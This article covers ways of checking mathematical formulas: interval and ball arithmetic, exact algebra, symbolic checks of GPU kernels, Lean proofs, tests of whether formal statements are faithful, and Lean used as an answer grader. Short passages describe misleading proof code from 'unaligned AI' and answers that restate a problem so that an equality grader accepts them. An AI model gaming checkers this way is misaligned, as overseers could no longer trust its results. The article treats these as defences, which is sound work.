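The bounds are usually wider than necessary, and they can become so wide that they are correct but useless, as in the example π = 0 ± 10¹²³ from *Computing hypergeometric functions rigorously* (2016). Computing with more digits usually narrows them, but it doesn't help if the formula is wrong or the library has a bug. When Johansson compared Arb with MPFR, a mature library for high-precision arithmetic, he found that MPFR gave some wrong square roots, Bessel functions and zeta values. *Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* guards against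 such bugs by repeating its verification with a second implementation of interval arithmetic.

### Adding exact algebra and stated domains

Since balls can't prove equality, a checker also needs exact algebra. *Calcium* (Johansson, 2020), a library for exact constants, combines the two. To test whether a number is zero, it first simplifies the number using the algebraic relations it already has. If the result is 0, it returns True. Otherwise it computes a ball, and returns False if the ball excludes 0. If neither step settles the question, it looks for new relations, increases the precision and tries again. If it reaches a set limit without an answer, it returns Unknown.

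One example is log(√2 + √3)/log(5 + 2√6), which equals ½. A numerical search suggests that 2 log(√2 + √3) − log(5 + 2√6) is 0, but the program treats this only as a candidate. It then proves with exact algebra that (√2 + √3)² = 5 + 2√6, so the expression is a whole-number multiple of 2πi. Finally, it uses ball arithmetic to show that the whole number is 0. This step rules out a branch-cut error, which the algebra alone would miss.

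Calcium works with constants. For formulas with variables, *FunGrim* (Johansson, 2020) describes a library of about 2,600 entries in which each formula has stated conditions on its variables. To test a formula, a program picks random values that provably meet the conditions and evaluates the formula with exact algebra and Arb. For the false claim that √(x²) = x for all real x, the program returned True at 0, ½, √2, π and 1, then False at −½.

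The first test of the whole library found errors in 24 entries. Four formulas were wrong and six had the wrong conditions. The rest had faulty metadata or badly constructed expressions. One of the wrong conditions was for W₀(x log x) = log x, where W₀(y) is a solution w of weʷ = y. The library listed the equation for x ≥ −1/e, but it holds only for x ≥ 1/e. At x = 0.1, the left side is about −0.32 and the right side about −2.30. Testing random points could expose this mistake because the stated domain was too wide rather than too narrow.

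In this test, a formula passes at a point unless the result is False, so Unknown counts as a pass. The program could simplify the equation or inequality to True at one or more points for only 30% of the entries. For most of the others, a pass means that Arb found no contradiction.

### Refuting a claim with exact fractions

A checker can avoid rounding by substituting fractions. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) uses this to find bugs in GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of the calculation in AI systems. Developers keep rewriting these programs to make them faster, and usually test a new version by running it and a trusted one on random inputs and checking that the outputs agree within a tolerance.

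Racer runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula. SymPy then tries to simplify the difference between each pair of formulas to zero. If it succeeds for every output, the verdict is Equivalent. If an expression remains, Racer substitutes fractions for the variables and calculates exactly. In one case the difference was s(x₁ − x₂). Setting s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives 1, so Racer returns Inequivalent with those inputs as evidence. A result of 0 would have left the verdict at Unknown, since evaluation at one point "can refute but never prove". Fractions can't represent roots, exponentials and logarithms exactly, so for these Racer uses intervals and returns Inequivalent only if the interval for the difference excludes 0.

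Exact arithmetic catches errors small enough to fall within a numerical test's tolerance. One program stored 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a small constant, and later had to recover v. Squaring and inverting the stored value gives v + ε, so the program should have subtracted ε, but it added ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, it returned 1.00002 instead of 1. A test that allows for rounding would probably accept this, but an exact comparison gives a difference of 2ε.

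Testing with random fractions can still miss an error that occurs at a single value. For example, the function hardshrink should return 0 when its input equals a threshold λ, but one version returned the input unchanged. To find such cases, Racer also uses Z3, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a set of conditions. Racer counts an input from Z3 as a counterexample only if the exact calculation confirms it.

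Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels. Of these, 35 produced warnings about memory or timing, and Racer could expose the other 47 only by comparing outputs. SymPy's simplification alone exposed one of the 47, exact substitution exposed 36, and Z3 exposed four. People found the remaining six by reading the code in cases that Racer marked Unknown.

Racer proved 70.5% of the kernels equivalent in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in their other configurations. It did not run another 20.7% because they used features it doesn't support. Each proof covers only the configuration tested. It also assumes exact real arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out large rounding errors.

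### What a Lean proof adds

In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A theorem proved this way holds for every value its statement covers, and the proof doesn't depend on sampled points or on a simplifier's rules being valid.

Whoever receives the proof should still check a few things. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends checking that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from code written to mislead. To guard against misleading code in high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", it suggests a tool called comparator, which compares the proof with a trusted file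 containing the theorem's statement. Training a model on proofs that Lean accepts would be another reason to use comparator.

These precautions establish that the stated theorem has a proof, but not that it is the intended theorem. According to an answer in the Lean community's chat archive, the user needs to be certain only about the definitions and the statement, but these can be subtle. The DLMF states Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz) for every z that isn't an integer, because neither side has a value at the integers. Lean's mathematical library assigns values there, including 0 for division by zero, so the equation has a valid Lean proof for every complex z. A reader who didn't know this convention could mistake the theorem for a fact about the gamma function at the integers.

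### Checking what the theorem says

Mei and Douglas have developed a way to check such statements while translating the DLMF into Lean with language models. When they reported their progress in October 2026, they had proofs for 1,142 equations but had verified the statements of only 641. At least 501 equations therefore had proofs of statements that might not match the DLMF.

Their method combines three checks:

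- In the language-model review, GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the original. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean code into English without seeing its comments, and GPT-5.5 compares that translation with the original.
- The numerical check converts the Lean statement into code for mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic, and compares the two sides at points in the stated domain.
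- The vacuity check looks for statements that say nothing. It tests whether a trivial proof works. If a full proof exists, it also replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction.

A statement passes only if the review finds it faithful and neither of the other checks fails. Mei and Douglas tested the method on 471 statements from their project, 182 of them correct and 289 wrong.

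| Method | Wrong statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 72 of 232 (31.0%) | 12.1% |
| LeanScorer, in which a model grades each part of a statement | 10 of 93 (10.8%) | 54.4% |

The combined method made the fewest false acceptances, but it flagged nearly half of the correct statements. That is tolerable when an expert reviews the flags with help from software agents, as in this project. In a training run, nobody reviews the flags, so the method would withhold the reward from almost half of the correct answers.

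The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also biased towards the combined method. One hundred of the wrong statements came from the project's own list of corrected errors, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of them. The gap was much smaller on the 184 deliberate errors, historical errors and misprints, where the combined method missed five and GPT-5.5 missed eight. GPT-5.5's other 20 misses were among the remaining 105 wrong statements, nearly all of which came from the project's list.

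Two outside collections give a fairer comparison. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, 9.2% of the statements accepted by the combined method were wrong, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. On Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems, the figures were 1.9% and 4.4%.

#### Which errors the numerical check catches

Mei and Douglas also made 160 wrong statements by altering ones from their library. They used these to measure how often a numerical check accepts formulas known to be wrong, which the earlier DLMF tests did not measure.

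| Deliberate error | Statements | Flagged by numerical check | Flagged by back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch or phase | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Mishandled pole | 20 | 13 | 18 |
| Wrong scaling | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Part of the source left out | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Impossible hypotheses | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All kinds, including those not listed | 160 | 111 | 152 |

The numerical check missed about three in ten of these errors. It missed every statement with impossible hypotheses because no values satisfy them, which leaves nothing to sample. But it raised no false alarms on the 83 correct statements also tested.

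The numerical check and the language-model review also test different things. On seven misprints in the DLMF, the numerical check flagged five of the printed formulas and none of the corrected ones. The language model's back-translation check flagged all seven corrected formulas, presumably because they no longer matched the page. The project has also led to corrections in the DLMF. Equation 20.13.5, for example, had the wrong theta function. At one test point, the sum on one side was 1.5982, but the printed function gave 0.3972.

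On Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the collection labelled correct, and expert review found real defects in all 41. Most were errors in the original text that the Lean version had copied faithfully. One theorem claims, for suitable functions f, that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − (the Taylor polynomial of f of degree m, divided by f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |z| and the right side is C|z|². Whatever C is, the claim fails when z is small enough. With C = 100 and z = 0.001, for example, it says that 0.001 is at most 0.0001. None of the language-model methods flagged this theorem.

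The numerical check flagged 12 statements in RLM25, a collection from research projects. Mei and Douglas write that eight of these had real defects and four were false alarms. Their table also gives four false alarms but lists only seven real defects, which doesn't add up to 12. The false alarms arose because the checker had matched some Lean definitions with the wrong mpmath functions.

The case that led to the vacuity check concerns the zeros of a Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane. The DLMF lists them in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase. No such list exists, because some of the later zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so the theorem had a valid proof but applied to nothing. All the language-model reviewers accepted it, and only the vacuity check exposed the problem.

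Mei and Douglas warn that their numerical check often misses a wrong domain. The Lean statement may cover fewer values than the original, which they call a common failure, or it may include isolated points where the equation fails.

The numerical check was also the most expensive of the three, at about $0.20 per statement, and took about 77 seconds for each. It made 3,961 API calls for 1,539 statements, so it evidently used language models for part of the work, probably to convert the statements into code.

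### Lean as a grader

Lean can also grade answers. In the checker that Liu and colleagues tested, a language model writes the claim that the answer being graded equals the reference answer, and Lean tries to prove it. This checker can compare some answers that SymPy-based graders can't, such as the interval [0, 1] and the set of real x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

A checker that tests only for equality would accept an answer that restates the problem. If the problem is to find the limit of 2/n as n grows, "the limit of 2/n" equals the reference answer, 0, but solves nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore allow Lean only five automatic proof methods, which do arithmetic, rearrange algebra and apply library results. These methods should be too weak to prove that a restated problem equals the reference answer. For example, the checker rejected the set of x with x² − 5x + 6 > 0 when the reference was x <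 2 or x > 3, although the two sets are equal.

In the test on 300 answers, the checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected four. One of the four was the rounded decimal 0.4667. Two were rejected because another program had extracted an intermediate result instead of the final answer. For the fourth, the proof methods couldn't show that x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 and x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 are the same equation. A rejection therefore means only that the checker found no proof using the permitted methods.

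The checker accepted no wrong answers, which is encouraging, but only 158 of the answers were wrong, so the true rate of false acceptances could still be about 2%. The checker also depends on the reference answer and on the language model that translates both answers into Lean, so a mistake in either could make a wrong answer pass.

### One identity from start to finish

Equation 15.8.18 in the DLMF shows how these methods fit together. It concerns the hypergeometric function F(a, b; c; z), which for |z| < 1 is the sum

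1 + (ab/c)z + (a(a + 1)b(b + 1)/(2c(c + 1)))z² + …

With c = (a + b + 1)/2, the equation is

F(a, b; c; z) = F(a/2, b/2; c; 4z(1 − z)).

**Stating the domain would make a pass more trustworthy.** MaRDI's *DLMF:15.8.E18*, a separate online copy of the entry, gives the condition that the real part of z is less than ½. The sum also divides by c, c + 1 and so on, so c can't be 0 or a negative whole number. This excludes a + b = −1, −3, −5 and so on. The check also has to specify which value of F to use. DLMF's *§15.8 Transformations of Variable* specifies principal values for its first formulas, and we can use them here too.

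**Finding the cuts.** The principal value of F has a cut where its last argument is a real number greater than 1. The left side of the identity therefore has its cut along the real axis beyond 1. On the right side, the argument 4z(1 − z) equals 1 − (2z − 1)², which is real and greater than 1 only when 2z − 1 is a nonzero imaginary number, so the cut runs along the vertical line where the real part of z is ½. The cuts leave two regions, which are the half-plane to the left of this line and the half-plane to its right with the real axis beyond 1 removed.

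**Sample each region.** The table uses a = b = 1, for which both sides can be written with arcsines.

| z | Region | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Left | 0.6232 | 0.6232 |
| ¼ | Left | 1.2092 | 1.2092 |
| i | Left | 0.6902 + 0.4097i | 0.6902 + 0.4097i |
| ¾ | Right | 2.4184 | 1.2092 |
| 1 − i | Right | 0.5301 − 0.9152i | 0.6902 + 0.4097i |

The two sides agree in the left region and differ in the right one, so the condition on z is necessary. They differ because 4z(1 − z) doesn't change when 1 − z replaces z, so the right side of the equation has the same value at ¼ and ¾, but the left side doesn't. A real checker should also draw several values of a and b, because one pair could be a special case.

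The checker repeats the calculation in ball arithmetic, raising the precision from 64 to 128 and then 256 binary digits. At ¾ and 1 − i, narrow balls for the two sides of the equation do not overlap, which proves the equation fails there. At the other three points, the balls overlap however narrow they become, so the verdict remains Unknown.

**Attempt a proof.** Both sides are holonomic, so we can compare their differential equations. The left side satisfies

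z(1 − z)y″ + c(1 − 2z)y′ − aby = 0.

To show that the right side satisfies the same differential equation, the computer algebra system substitutes w = 4z(1 − z) into the standard equation for F(a/2, b/2; c; w). Confirming that the two equations match takes only polynomial algebra, which the system can do with certainty.

Both sides equal 1 at z = 0. This is a singular point of the differential equation, so we have to check that sharing this value is enough to make the two sides agree nearby. If we write a solution as 1 + y₁z + y₂z² + …, the equation determines each coefficient from the one before, provided that c isn't 0 or a negative whole number. Only one such series exists, so the two sides agree near 0. Neither has a cut in the left half-plane, so by the identity theorem they agree throughout it. The proof covers every allowed a, b and z.

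Anyone checking this argument in Lean would also have to confirm that Lean's F has the same branch cut and that the theorem has the same conditions. For the DLMF's chapter on hypergeometric functions, Mei and Douglas had proofs of 157 of the 202 equations but had verified only 52 statements.

A checker may have to stop before it finds a proof, so its report should give the domain and points it tested and the precision it used, and include only conclusions that the completed work supports.

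| Work completed | What the checker can report |
|---|---|
| Floating-point comparison at the three points on the left | No difference above the tolerance at those points, for a = b = 1 |
| Ball arithmetic at the same points | Any difference there is smaller than a stated bound |
| Disjoint balls at z = ¾ | The equation is false at that point, for a = b = 1 |
| Differential equation, starting value and cuts | The equation is true for every allowed a, b and z |
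| Lean proof with an unreviewed statement | The Lean theorem is true, but it may not be equation 15.8.18 |
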